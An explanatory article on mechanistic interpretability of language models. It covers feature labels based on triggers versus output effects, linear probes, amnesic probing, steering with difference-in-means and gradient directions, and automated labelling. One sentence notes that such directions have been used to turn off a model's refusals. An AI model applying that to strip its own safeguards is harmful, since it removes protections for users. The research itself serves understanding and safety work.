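# Describing the Internals of Language Models by Subject Matter and by Functional Role

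## What is the difference between naming a component's subject matter and naming its role?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Training shapes its internal workings, and its developers mostly do not know how it arrives at a given sentence. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out. Much of their work is splitting a model into components and writing a short label for each. A component is any part of a model that can be labeled, whether a single unit or a pattern spread over thousands of units.

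Some labels name a component's subject matter, such as hair, contract law, or harmful requests. Others name its role, the job it does while the model produces text, such as copying a name from earlier in the sentence or triggering a refusal. Lists of labels often mix the two, which is harmless for many purposes but can cause problems when someone acts on a label. Suppose a safety team finds a component labelled "harmful requests" and wants the model to refuse such requests more often. The team can't tell from the label what amplifying the component would do. If the component only detects harmful requests, it may be useful for monitoring, but amplifying it may have no effect on refusals, or may push the model towards writing harmful requests of its own.

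### The parts of a language model

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Google's open model Gemma-2, which interpretability researchers often study, has 26 layers in its smallest version and 42 in the next size up. Each layer adds something to the vector at every token position, so the earlier contents remain part of the sum. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares it to an addressable memory, with one stream per token position.

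Attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) both add to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, gathers information from the positions with high weights, and adds the result to the current position's stream. An MLP works within a single position and consists of many neurons, each with an input vector, w_in, and an output vector, w_out. A neuron's activation is n = g(x · w_in), where x is the current state of the stream and g is a simple nonlinear function, so the activation depends on how well the stream matches the input vector. The neuron then adds n × w_out to the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the input vectors as pattern detectors and the output vectors as values that the activations scale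 up. Nothing in the architecture requires what a neuron adds to concern the same thing as what it detects.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit, which the model converts into a probability of coming next. Since the stream is a sum, so are the logits:

logits = (token vector + all attention head outputs + all MLP outputs) × unembedding matrix

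Researchers can therefore calculate how much any single head or neuron contributes directly to any word's score. Its indirect contribution is harder to calculate, because later layers also use its output in their own computations.

Individual neurons are hard to label. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, note that a typical neuron performs many seemingly unrelated functions, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers have therefore turned to directions, which are vectors in the space of a model's activations. A direction can involve many neurons, and researchers often take one direction to represent one concept.

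The usual way to find directions without deciding beforehand what to look for is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few items from a large learned set:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), and x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The first step, the encoder, computes an activation for each item in the set, called a feature. The function σ and the training procedure keep most of these activations at zero. The second step, the decoder, adds up the vectors of the active features to get x̂, an approximation of x. The approximation can be rough. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstruction from an SAE of 16 million features. The model's language modelling fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

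An SAE feature has the same two sides as a neuron. Its encoder weights determine when it becomes active, and its decoder vector is what it adds to the residual stream. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) treats a feature as this pair, whereas earlier work usually identified it with the decoder vector alone. The paper also points out that either side may be interpretable without the other.

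### Tools for reading and for intervening

A component's triggers are the inputs that activate it. To find them, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages with the highest activations, and look for what those passages share. A probe starts from the concept instead. Researchers label a set of texts (true or false, polite or rude) and train a simple classifier to predict the label from the model's activations. If the classifier is linear, it gives a direction for the concept. Detection means using a component or a probe to tell whether a concept is present. None of this involves the model's behavior, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output.

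The output effect of a component is the change in what the model writes when the component becomes stronger or weaker. The cheapest way to estimate it is the logit lens, which multiplies an internal vector by the unembedding matrix and lists the tokens that the vector would directly promote or suppress. This captures the direct effect only, and it needs no change to the model's run. The other tools do intervene:

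- Steering adds a direction to the stream, or raises a feature's activation, while the model writes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, raise the chosen feature by a multiple of the largest feature activation at that layer, and they count steering as a success only if the text stays coherent.
- Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting its activation to zero, to see what changes.
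- Activation patching copies an internal state from one run into another. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of the prompts "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is". If moving one component's state from the Italian run into the French run shifts the answer from Paris towards Rome, that state carries something on which the difference depends. The method is blind to whatever the two prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

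### One feature, two labels

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) opens with a feature whose triggers differ from its effect on the output. It activates mainly on sentences about finance and business with an element of competition, but amplifying it promotes the concept of war.

Based on the trigger evidence alone, "business competition" would be a sensible label for the feature. A reader of that label would correctly expect the feature to activate on reports of rival bids and price cuts. The reader would also expect that turning it up makes the model write about companies and markets, but the text drifts towards war instead.

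Someone with only the output evidence would label the feature "war". A reader of that label would correctly predict the effect of steering, but would wrongly expect the feature to respond to battle reports and military history. Anyone who used the feature to detect violent content would get false positives from financial news.

Combining the two findings, Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that the feature promotes the concept of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war". English uses "war" for these nonviolent rivalries, so a model that predicts English text needs some way to supply the word there. The combined description has the form of a rule that raises the odds of "war" where the text concerns competition. "Business competition" is the rule's condition and "war" is its consequence. A reader given only one of these labels may assume that the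 other half of the rule concerns the same subject. That assumption is correct for many features, which is perhaps why people still make it.

### The evidence for a label and the kind of label

Researchers derive both subject-matter labels and role labels from a component's triggers, and they derive both kinds from its effects too. For example, "business competition" and "war", the two labels for the business-and-war feature, both name subjects, but one is based on the feature's triggers and the other on its effects.

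| | Label names a subject matter | Label names a role |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from triggers | "business competition" | "first word of a sentence" |
| Evidence from output effects | "promotes war words" | "copies an earlier name" |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues give "first word of a sentence" as one of their sample labels for automated labelling. A researcher would arrive at it by noticing that, in highly activating text, the active tokens all open sentences. The label describes a limited role, marking a position in the structure of the text, rather than a topic. It doesn't specify what later layers do with that information. This is the least certain cell of the table, and some researchers would not separate it from the one to its left. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), for example, uses "concept" both for syntactic roles such as direct objects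 and for categories such as capital cities and legal terms.

The label "promotes war words" mostly names a subject matter, though its verb makes it look like a role. Any feature with a readable logit-lens list promotes something, so only the topic of the list distinguishes this feature from other such features. A reader learns from the label what the effect is about, but very little about how the component fits into a computation.

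The label "copies an earlier name" is different because it describes an operation that stays the same while the topic varies. The component raises the score of "Mary" if the text mentions Mary, and of "John" if it mentions John, so no list of subjects would capture what it does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) writes X for a feature that detects some property, prev(X) for one that detects that X was present at the previous token, and say(X) for one that causes the model to produce an output with that property. In this notation, a copying head turns whatever X it finds into say(X), and a previous-token head turns X into prev(X). The three features share a subject but have different roles in the computation, and each head is best described by the conversion it performs.

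Lindsey and colleagues found the same distinction in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic. They gave it the start of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model completes with "Austin". They labelled one group of active features "capital" and another "say a capital". When they suppressed the "capital" group, the "say a capital" group weakened too, while features for Texas stayed largely the same. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, "say a capital" was largely unaffected, and the model named the capitals of other states. Someone cataloguing these features by topic would put "capital" and "say a capital" under one heading and miss that the first helps activate the second.

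Some components may have a role but no subject matter. Liu and Deng looked for SAE features that influence which positions the next layer's attention heads attend to. Some of these features, when active at a position, make that position attend to a few targets; others make their position a target that many later positions attend to. Liu and Deng ablated such features in running models and compared each with an ordinary feature of matched size that was active at the same position. Features of the first kind altered the relevant attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as their matched partners, depending on the model and layer, and features of the second kind by 9 to 37 times as much. Liu and Deng note that a feature can have this effect without corresponding to any recognisable token on either its input or its output side. No subject-matter label would be true of such a feature,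 but labelling may still produce one, since Sharkey and colleagues point out that strongly activating examples often yield plausible explanations even for arbitrarily chosen directions.

The table's columns are harder to tell apart than its rows. Anyone can check whether a researcher looked at inputs or outputs, but the line between what a component is about and what it does is partly a matter of interpretation. Some philosophers hold that a state has its content only because of how it is used.

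### What counts as a better description

Sharkey and colleagues treat every label as a hypothesis and propose testing how well it predicts the network's behavior. For a component, this test involves three separate predictions, and a label can do well on one and badly on another.

One test of a label is whether it predicts when the component activates. The best-known version comes from a 2023 OpenAI study of the neurons of GPT-2 XL. A second language model received a neuron's label and a passage of text and guessed the neuron's activation on each token. The score was the correlation between the guesses and the real values. According to Feldhus and Kopf, only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or higher. Some of the low scores are due to neurons that serve several unrelated functions, and some may be due to the guessing model. Even so, the result is sobering, because the labels were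 based on what activates each neuron and the test measured only how well they predicted activation.

Subject labels and role labels can also lead a reader to expect different results when someone intervenes on a component. Arad and colleagues describe a Gemma-2 feature for which the logit lens lists variants of the word "primary", so the obvious subject label is "primary". The feature does activate on that word. Steering with it at moderate strength had no visible effect on the subject of the text. At high strength, the model began to repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A role label such as "registers that the current word is 'primary'" would have led a reader to expect this, since "school" tends to follow "primary", but the subject label would not have.

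The "hair" feature showed the opposite pattern. At a suitable steering strength, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess, and at excessive strength it wrote "hair" over and over. None of the tokens that activated the feature most strongly were among the hair words on its logit-lens list. Those tokens suggest that the feature is poor at finding the word in a text, even though it works well for making a model write about hair.

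The hardest thing to predict from a label is what the model will do on inputs unlike those used to produce the label, a change researchers call a distribution shift. Labels can fail under such a shift because they reflect the peculiarities of the text they were based on. Sharkey and colleagues describe a 2021 study of the language model BERT in which human annotators assigned dramatically different meanings to the same directions, depending on which dataset the example sentences came from. They also mention image classifiers that recognise fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A component that detects those fingers might be labelled "fish" on the basis of holiday photographs, and removing it might even stop the classifier from recognising the fish in those photographs, but it would not detect fish in an aquarium.

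This last test also differs in that it concerns the whole model. A description can be true of a component yet predict little about the model's output, because other components contribute to the same answer and may compensate for one that a researcher removes. Averages can hide this problem. Sharkey and colleagues cite work on circuits (groups of components that together perform a task) in which a circuit reproduced the model's average performance well but its behavior on individual inputs poorly.

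By these standards, "business competition" predicts when the feature activates but not the effects of intervening on it, while "war" predicts the effects but not the activations. The combined description should predict both, and it also applies to cases outside the original examples. If the feature promotes "war" wherever a text concerns rivalry, it should activate in a story about two universities competing for the same students, and ablating it there should make the word less likely. If it does not activate because it actually responds to financial vocabulary, the description is wrong, and the original examples would not have revealed the error.

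## If a concept can be read from a model's activations, does the model use it?

Probing can find a direction in a model's activations that tracks a concept, but the model relies on such directions only for some concepts. To find out whether a model represents the truth of a statement, for example, a researcher can run a few hundred true and false sentences through it and look for a direction that separates the two sets. This is a quick way to get a subject-matter description. But the direction soon gets a name like "the truth direction", which also suggests a functional role, that the model relies on the direction when it produces an answer. Researchers have been testing that assumption since about 2019, and several studies from 2026 found that a direction that detects a concept almost perfectly can be nearly useless for controlling it.

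### What a linear probe measures

A linear probe takes the activation vector h at one layer and one token position of a labelled text and estimates the probability that the concept is present:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w has one weight for each coordinate of h, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, and leaves the language model unchanged. With more than two labels, as for parts of speech, w becomes a matrix A with one row per label, and the probe computes softmax(Ah + b), which gives each label a probability. The researcher then scores the probe on texts outside its training set. One common score is the AUC, the chance that a random text with the concept gets a higher value than a random text without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect separation.

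A high probe score shows that a linear readout can find the information, but not that the model uses it. The researcher added the probe, and no later layer has to compute w · h or anything like it. The residual stream carries hundreds or thousands of numbers for each token, and some of the information they encode may be left over from earlier steps.

The probe may also do part of the work itself. If the activations identify the current word, a flexible enough probe can memorise a table of words and labels and score well on nearly any task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to read off each word's part of speech from a set of 45 tags. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it in all contexts, so that "cat" might always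 count as a preposition. ELMo had no reason to encode such a rule, so they put any success down to memorisation by the probe. The selectivity of a probe is the difference between its two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the second could learn almost any labelling. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes the identity of the word easier to read, which helps a lot in guessing its part of speech.

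*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure penalises complicated probes without any tuning of their settings. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the premise of the control. Random labels may not rule out the representation as a source of success, since a vector that identifies a word already contains the information needed to look up its tag in any word-to-tag table. The paper's own method scored 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite.

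Researchers still use control tasks, and now adapt them to the shortcut they most suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To rule this out, the control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the control, by an average AUC margin of 0.284 on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 0.263 on a Qwen model with 7 billion. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. But even a perfectly selective probe would not show whether any later layer uses the information the probe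 reads.

### Deleting the information

If a model relies on a property, deleting that property from the activations should hurt its performance. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT, a Google model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They chose six linguistic properties that a probe could read well. For each property, they trained a linear classifier, removed its directions from the activations by projection, and trained a new classifier on the result. They repeated this until no classifier could do better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

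| Property removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
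| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Before any property was removed, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. This figure is high because, in this version of the experiment, the input included the word to be predicted. The probe read phrase boundaries more accurately than dependency labels, which give a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object. Yet removing the phrase boundaries slightly improved BERT's predictions. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal (a rank correlation of 0.085), though six properties are few for estimating a correlation. They suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and no longer need them by the last. When they hid the target word, as in BERT's training, removing the boundaries lowered accuracy by about one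 point.

The large drops at the top of the table are weaker evidence than they first seemed. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves almost nothing, whichever directions they are. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties. For dependency labels and fine-grained parts of speech, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones, so those drops are no evidence that the deleted property mattered.

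They then tried methods that alter the activations less. Mean projection takes the average activation for a label, subtracts the average for all the other labels, and removes only the resulting direction, so removing 41 labels means removing 41 directions. Word prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 79.5% when they removed dependency labels, to 65.4% when they removed fine-grained parts of speech, and to 86.9% when they removed coarse ones. Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy by less than half a point. LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a label, lowered accuracy less than mean projection did. BERT therefore does seem to use parts of speech to predict words, but far less than the first experiment suggested. Most of the lost accuracy was on function words such as determiners and conjunctions.

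### Directions from averages

Differences between averages are also the basis of a very common recipe for steering. The researcher collects activations for inputs with the concept and inputs without it, and subtracts one average from the other:

d = mean(h | concept present) − mean(h | concept absent)

This difference-in-means direction can detect the concept, because the projection h · d tends to be higher when the concept is present. It also seems well suited to steering, because adding d to every activation in the group without the concept moves that group's mean to the mean of the other group. Researchers have used such a direction to turn off a model's refusals. But d includes every average difference between the two groups, including by-products that no later layer uses.

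A trained probe's weights are a riskier choice for steering, because the probe is trained only to separate the classes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits the direction of a probe for true and false statements into sparse autoencoder features. The features closest to the probe's direction are not necessarily the ones that drive the model's answers. Selecting features by both how active they are and how close they are to the probe flipped the model's behavior in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times the rate for closeness alone.

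### Activations for detecting, gradients for steering

*Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, September 2026) compares six ways to build a direction for a concept chosen in advance. The comparison covers 15 tasks, including gender, emotion, religion, grammatical number and copying the right name, and ten open models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. Each task uses pairs of words that could appear in the same context, such as "she" and "he".

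The methods differ in what they record for each word of a pair:

- Activation values: the researcher writes the word into the text and records the activation there.
- Activation gradients: the researcher leaves the word out and records how the loss for predicting it would respond to small changes in the activation.
- Parameter gradients: the same, but for small changes in the model's weights. Steering then means editing the weights.

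For each kind of signal, one method averages the differences between the two words. The other trains a small encoder and decoder to compress each difference into a single number and then reconstruct the difference.

The loss here is L = −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the word. For a small change δ to the activation,

L(h + δ) ≈ L(h) + δ · ∇L(h)

where the gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss changes along each coordinate of h. Suppose that two groups of activations differ greatly along some direction, but the gradient along it is zero. A probe will find the difference, yet a small push in that direction will leave the word's probability where it was. A direction made from activation values can consist largely of such differences. The gradient leaves them out, because computing it means working backwards from the output through all the later layers, so it reflects what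 those layers do with each coordinate. Its weakness is that the approximation holds only close to h, whereas steering often takes large steps.

Drechsel and Herbold's detection score is the worst of several measures of how well a direction separates the concept from neutral text and from rival concepts. Their intervention score is the average change in the target word's probability when they strengthen or weaken the concept while limiting harm to the model's general language ability. The table gives both scores for Qwen-3.5-2B, multiplied by 100 and averaged over eight tasks. It includes a logistic probe and an SAE feature for comparison.

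| Signal | Method | Detection | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation values | logistic probe | 98.9 | 0.9 |
| Activation values | average difference | 95.9 | 5.7 |
| Activation values | encoder and decoder | 91.1 | 5.9 |
| Activation values | best-matching SAE feature | 83.4 | 4.8 |
| Activation gradients | average difference | 87.0 | 16.8 |
| Activation gradients | encoder and decoder | 90.1 | 13.1 |
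| Parameter gradients | average difference | 93.4 | 17.4 |
| Parameter gradients | encoder and decoder | 77.5 | 12.0 |

The logistic probe detected the concepts almost perfectly, but steering with its weights moved the target word's probability by less than one percentage point. Steering with the averaged gradients moved it by about 17 points. Across all ten models, the pattern was the same but the gap was smaller, with averaged activation gradients steering about twice as well as averaged activation values.

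Some of this advantage comes from the set-up. The gradient methods start from the probability of the target word, and the intervention score measures changes in that same probability. Activation methods also learn from activations taken after the word appears, while steering has to act before it. When Drechsel and Herbold chose SAE features from the earlier position instead, the features' average intervention score rose only from 5.0 to 7.5 on the same scale. The choice of layer made a larger difference. Drechsel and Herbold usually intervened only at the layer where detection was best. Compared with intervening at all layers, this made steering weaker for averaged activation values and stronger for averaged activation gradients. When they used all layers for both, the gap between these two methods largely disappeared, though parameter gradients still scored highest.

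### Invented places and clean JSON

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B-it, the chat version of the smallest Gemma-2 model, about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, and about matched things that do. The model made up an answer in about 70% of the invented cases, but its activations separated invented from real entities perfectly from layer 5 onwards, with an AUC of 1.000.

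Galeone and colleagues tried to turn this information into refusals. Adding the difference-in-means direction made the model refuse less often. Amplifying an SAE feature that responds to unfamiliar names, by up to 50 times, did not change refusals. A second detecting direction worked better. They built it from the unembedding matrix by averaging the rows for cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" and subtracting the average for confident ones such as "The" and "Paris". With this direction, made-up answers fell from about 70% to about 40%, and the model still answered all 50 real questions.

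They attribute the weak effects to a stronger process that copies the name in the question. A logit lens near the end of the network gives "Nor", the first piece of "Norlandia", a probability of about 99%. Deleting the component along the detecting direction hardly changes that prediction.

Galeone and colleagues' contrasting case was output format. When asked for data in JSON, the same model always wraps it in code fences, the rows of backticks that set off code. They subtracted the unembedding row for the fence from the row for an opening brace. The resulting direction distinguishes fenced from clean output, and adding it at layers 20 to 25 removed the fences from every response while leaving the answers correct. None of 100 random directions had this effect. "Clean JSON" describes well both what this direction detects and what it does. This is perhaps unsurprising, because a direction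 defined as the difference between two output tokens is very likely to affect the model's choice between them when added shortly before that choice.

Galeone and colleagues warn against using the angle between a detecting direction and a controlling direction to predict whether a behavior can be steered. For invented entities, the cosine between the refusal direction and the detecting direction was 0.12 when the detecting direction was built from tokens and −0.06 when it was the difference in means. (A cosine of 1 means that two directions coincide, and unrelated directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value.) But when they built a detecting direction for output format from activations, it too was nearly at right angles to the direction that removes the fences, although format is easy to steer. The two directions that detect invented entities are also nearly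 at right angles to each other, so there is no single detecting direction from which to measure. The cases differed in whether the controlling direction could also detect. Its AUC was close to 1 for format but only about 0.7 for invented entities. A researcher can make this comparison only after finding a direction that steers.

The experiments are small, with 20 to 55 questions in most conditions and models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. The cosine also depends on the choice of tokens for each list, which is a matter of judgment. For example, "I" is on the favoured side of both the detecting and the refusal lists, while "It" is favoured in one and disfavoured in the other. Galeone and colleagues found similar cosines in four models, from 0.12 to 0.20, but they used the same lists for all four, so the agreement may partly reflect the lists. However, they tried five variants for each behavior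 and found the same contrast.

They also report a partial fix. Steering with the detecting direction turned 15 degrees towards the refusal direction raised refusals on a set of plausible-sounding inventions to 60%, from 13% without steering. In their only comparison with the unturned direction, the model refused 18 of 20 questions with the turned direction and 17 with the unturned one.

### Two studies of risk-taking

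People tend to take more risks after a paper loss, which they might still win back, than after a settled one. In *Representation Without Control* (May 2026), Walsh and Barkett asked whether Gemma 3 4B represents this difference and uses it. They computed a difference-in-means direction at layer 18 from 756 pairs of scenarios, with the loss settled in one version and still open in the other. The settled version scored higher along this direction in 91.1% of new pairs of the same kind, and in 80.6% of pairs where the model was asked to make a bet.

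They then steered the model along this direction while it chose wagers of up to 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change was zero at every strength. At a strength of 50, the average wager rose slightly whether they pushed towards "settled" (by 7 francs) or "open" (by 12 francs). A direction that controlled risk-taking should have raised wagers when pushed one way and lowered them when pushed the other. Within pairs, a larger difference along the direction also did not go with a larger difference in wagers. However, when Walsh and Barkett pooled the answers of 25 models without steering, the pattern did not match the human one, so it's hard to say what successful steering should have looked like.

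Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) reported in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* that risk-taking can be steered if the direction is built from the right examples. They compared nine ways of building a risk direction in four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured self-description with two questionnaires and behavior with two gambling tasks, in which the player earns a growing reward by turning over cards or pumping up a balloon.

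Directions built from descriptions of risk-loving or adventurous people changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed behavior in none of the 40 combinations of method, model and task. Directions built from the model's own choices in the gambling tasks changed behavior in all 16 combinations, with little effect on the answers. Directions built from task instructions, such as an order to flip as many cards as possible, changed both answers and behavior. But much of their effect on behavior seemed to come from cues about large quantities. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed these and other surface cues, 32% of that effect remained.

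A researcher could have labelled all of these directions "risk-taking". Even the directions that changed behavior kept only 7% of their effect when Kocielnik and colleagues moved them from one gambling task to the other. The label "raises the number of cards turned over" would be less interesting but would describe what steering does more accurately.

### What a failed intervention leaves open

These null results don't rule out that the model uses the concept. An intervention tests one direction, at one place and strength, and may fail because of any of those choices. Walsh and Barkett make this point about their own study, which steered at one layer and one token position. The October results support it, since someone who had tried only the directions from personality descriptions would have wrongly concluded that risk-taking in these models could not be steered.

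Language is another example. In Drechsel and Herbold's comparison, the direction for a text's language produced some of the smallest effects of any task. But *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that adding a language direction reliably changes the language in which several families of models write, though the best layer varied with the model and the pair of languages. The two studies built their directions differently, and Drechsel and Herbold measured a single word's probability, while *Steering the Language Axis* measured generated text. A null result in the first kind of test is therefore weak evidence about the outcome of the second.

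Deleting a direction has a similar problem. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) deleted a probe's direction from the activations of small models and then trained a fresh probe on what remained. The fresh probe recovered the original accuracy in every case. For example, a model might store a quantity y twice, as h = (y, y). If the probe reads the first copy, deleting its direction leaves (0, y), and a later layer that reads the second copy is unaffected. The researcher sees no drop in performance and wrongly concludes that the model did not use y.

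Jiang then removed directions one after another until no linear probe could find the quantity. In a pretrained model that tracks whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, deleting the first direction had reduced accuracy by 0.02%, while deleting the whole set removed almost all of it. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found this iterative method too destructive in BERT. In the two pretrained models for which Jiang gives overall figures, however, deletion reduced relative accuracy by 71% and 89%, while equally large random deletions reduced it by under 3%. The probes were most accurate several layers after the layer where deletion did the most harm, so a researcher who chooses a layer by probe accuracy may intervene in the wrong place.

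Other parts of the model may also compensate for an intervention. Galeone and colleagues found that a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters damped the effect of an intervention that had worked in the smaller one. A successful intervention can also be misleading. Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which an intervention changed the output through a normally dormant pathway, so the effect was little evidence of how the model usually reaches its answer.

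Showing convincingly that a model doesn't use a concept therefore takes more than one failed attempt at steering. The researcher needs to try several layers and strengths, delete the concept until a newly trained probe can't find it, and compare the result with equally large random deletions. Even these tests cover only what a linear probe can detect. If the model also stores the concept in a nonlinear form, later layers could still use it after the deletion.

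## How are features described from what activates them and from what they promote?

Automated labelling describes features or neurons that nobody has named yet, whereas probing searches for a direction that tracks a chosen concept. Public SAEs for Gemma-2 have 16,000 or 65,000 features per layer, so language models write nearly all of the labels. Most labelling pipelines use only the inputs that activate a feature. Since 2025, researchers have also built labels from the tokens a feature promotes, and the two methods often produce different labels for the same feature.

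### Labels from activating texts

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI set the pattern in 2023 with *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, in which GPT-4 labelled the neurons of GPT-2. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, set out the procedure as researchers now run it:

1. Run a large body of text through the model and record the feature's activation on every token.
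2. Keep the passages with the strongest activations. The version that follows Bills and colleagues keeps five, and a later one keeps twenty.
3. Show the passages to a second model, the explainer. Either each token comes with its activation as a number, or brackets mark the tokens that activated the feature. In the five-passage version, the explainer completes the sentence "the main thing this neuron does is find".
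4. Score the label by how well it predicts activations.

Bills and colleagues scored a label by simulation, in which another model uses the label to predict activations and the predictions are compared with the real values. Simulation takes a lot of compute, and several tests now require less. In a detection test, an evaluator model reads passages and decides which fit the label. In a generation test, it writes new passages from the label, and the researcher checks whether they activate the feature. The two tests reveal different mistakes. A label that is too narrow does well on generation, because everything the evaluator writes from it activates the feature, but does badly on detection, because many passages that activate the feature don't fit the label. A label that is too broad has the opposite problem.

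Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, give the example of a feature that responds to the idiom "under one's belt" and carries the label "belt". The label looks right when someone checks it against the passages that activate the feature. But an evaluator that writes sentences about belts will mostly write about clothing, and these sentences don't activate the feature. Simulation scores can also hide problems. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, Puri and colleagues found many neurons that had high simulation scores but also activated strongly on text unrelated to their labels. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, in *Beyond Top Activations*, make a similar criticism of evaluations by human raters, who typically see only the inputs with the highest activations.

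Huang and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They found that some text that fitted an OpenAI label did not activate the neuron (an error of precision), and some text that activated the neuron did not fit the label (an error of recall). They also intervened on the neurons and, according to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, found that the neurons had no causal influence on the concepts their labels named. In a 2024 study by Paulo and colleagues, several scores for predicting activations had a weak negative correlation with a score based on interventions. Making a label better at describing what activates a feature may therefore not make it better at describing the feature's effects.

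### Labels from promoted tokens

Gur-Arieh and colleagues reported the feature that activates on business competition and promotes "war". They also proposed two ways to label a feature by its effect on the model's output. Both produce a list of tokens, which an explainer model turns into a label.

VocabProj is the logit lens applied to the feature's own vector v_f, which for an SAE feature is normally its decoder vector:

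w = W_U · LayerNorm(v_f)

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix and LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model performs just before unembedding. The result w has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, and the explainer receives the 50 tokens with the highest entries and the 50 with the lowest. Like any use of the logit lens, VocabProj captures only direct effects. In a small trial, Gur-Arieh and colleagues also projected the encoder vector, which determines when the feature activates. On Llama-3.1, 14% of the resulting labels predicted the triggers, against 27% of the labels from the decoder vector, but the margins of error were wide and overlapped.

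TokenChange does run the model. The researcher passes 32 random snippets of 32 tokens through it, then passes them through again with the feature clamped, which means held at a chosen high value m. Each token t in the vocabulary gets a score:

change(t) = average over all positions of [logit of t with the feature at m − logit of t without intervention]

The explainer receives the tokens whose logits changed most. Because the intervention's effect passes through all the later layers, TokenChange captures indirect effects as well as direct ones.

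VocabProj and TokenChange both take little computation. For the MLP features of Gemma-2 2B, collecting activating texts takes roughly 140 times as much computation as VocabProj and 390 times as much as TokenChange, even with a fairly small sample of text. The main weakness of VocabProj and TokenChange is that they can describe a feature only in terms of vocabulary tokens. A feature that tracks position in a sentence, for example, may promote no recognisable set of words. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also did not distinguish the concepts a feature promotes from those it suppresses.

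### Two tests of the same label

To compare the methods, Gur-Arieh and colleagues put every label through an input test and an output test.

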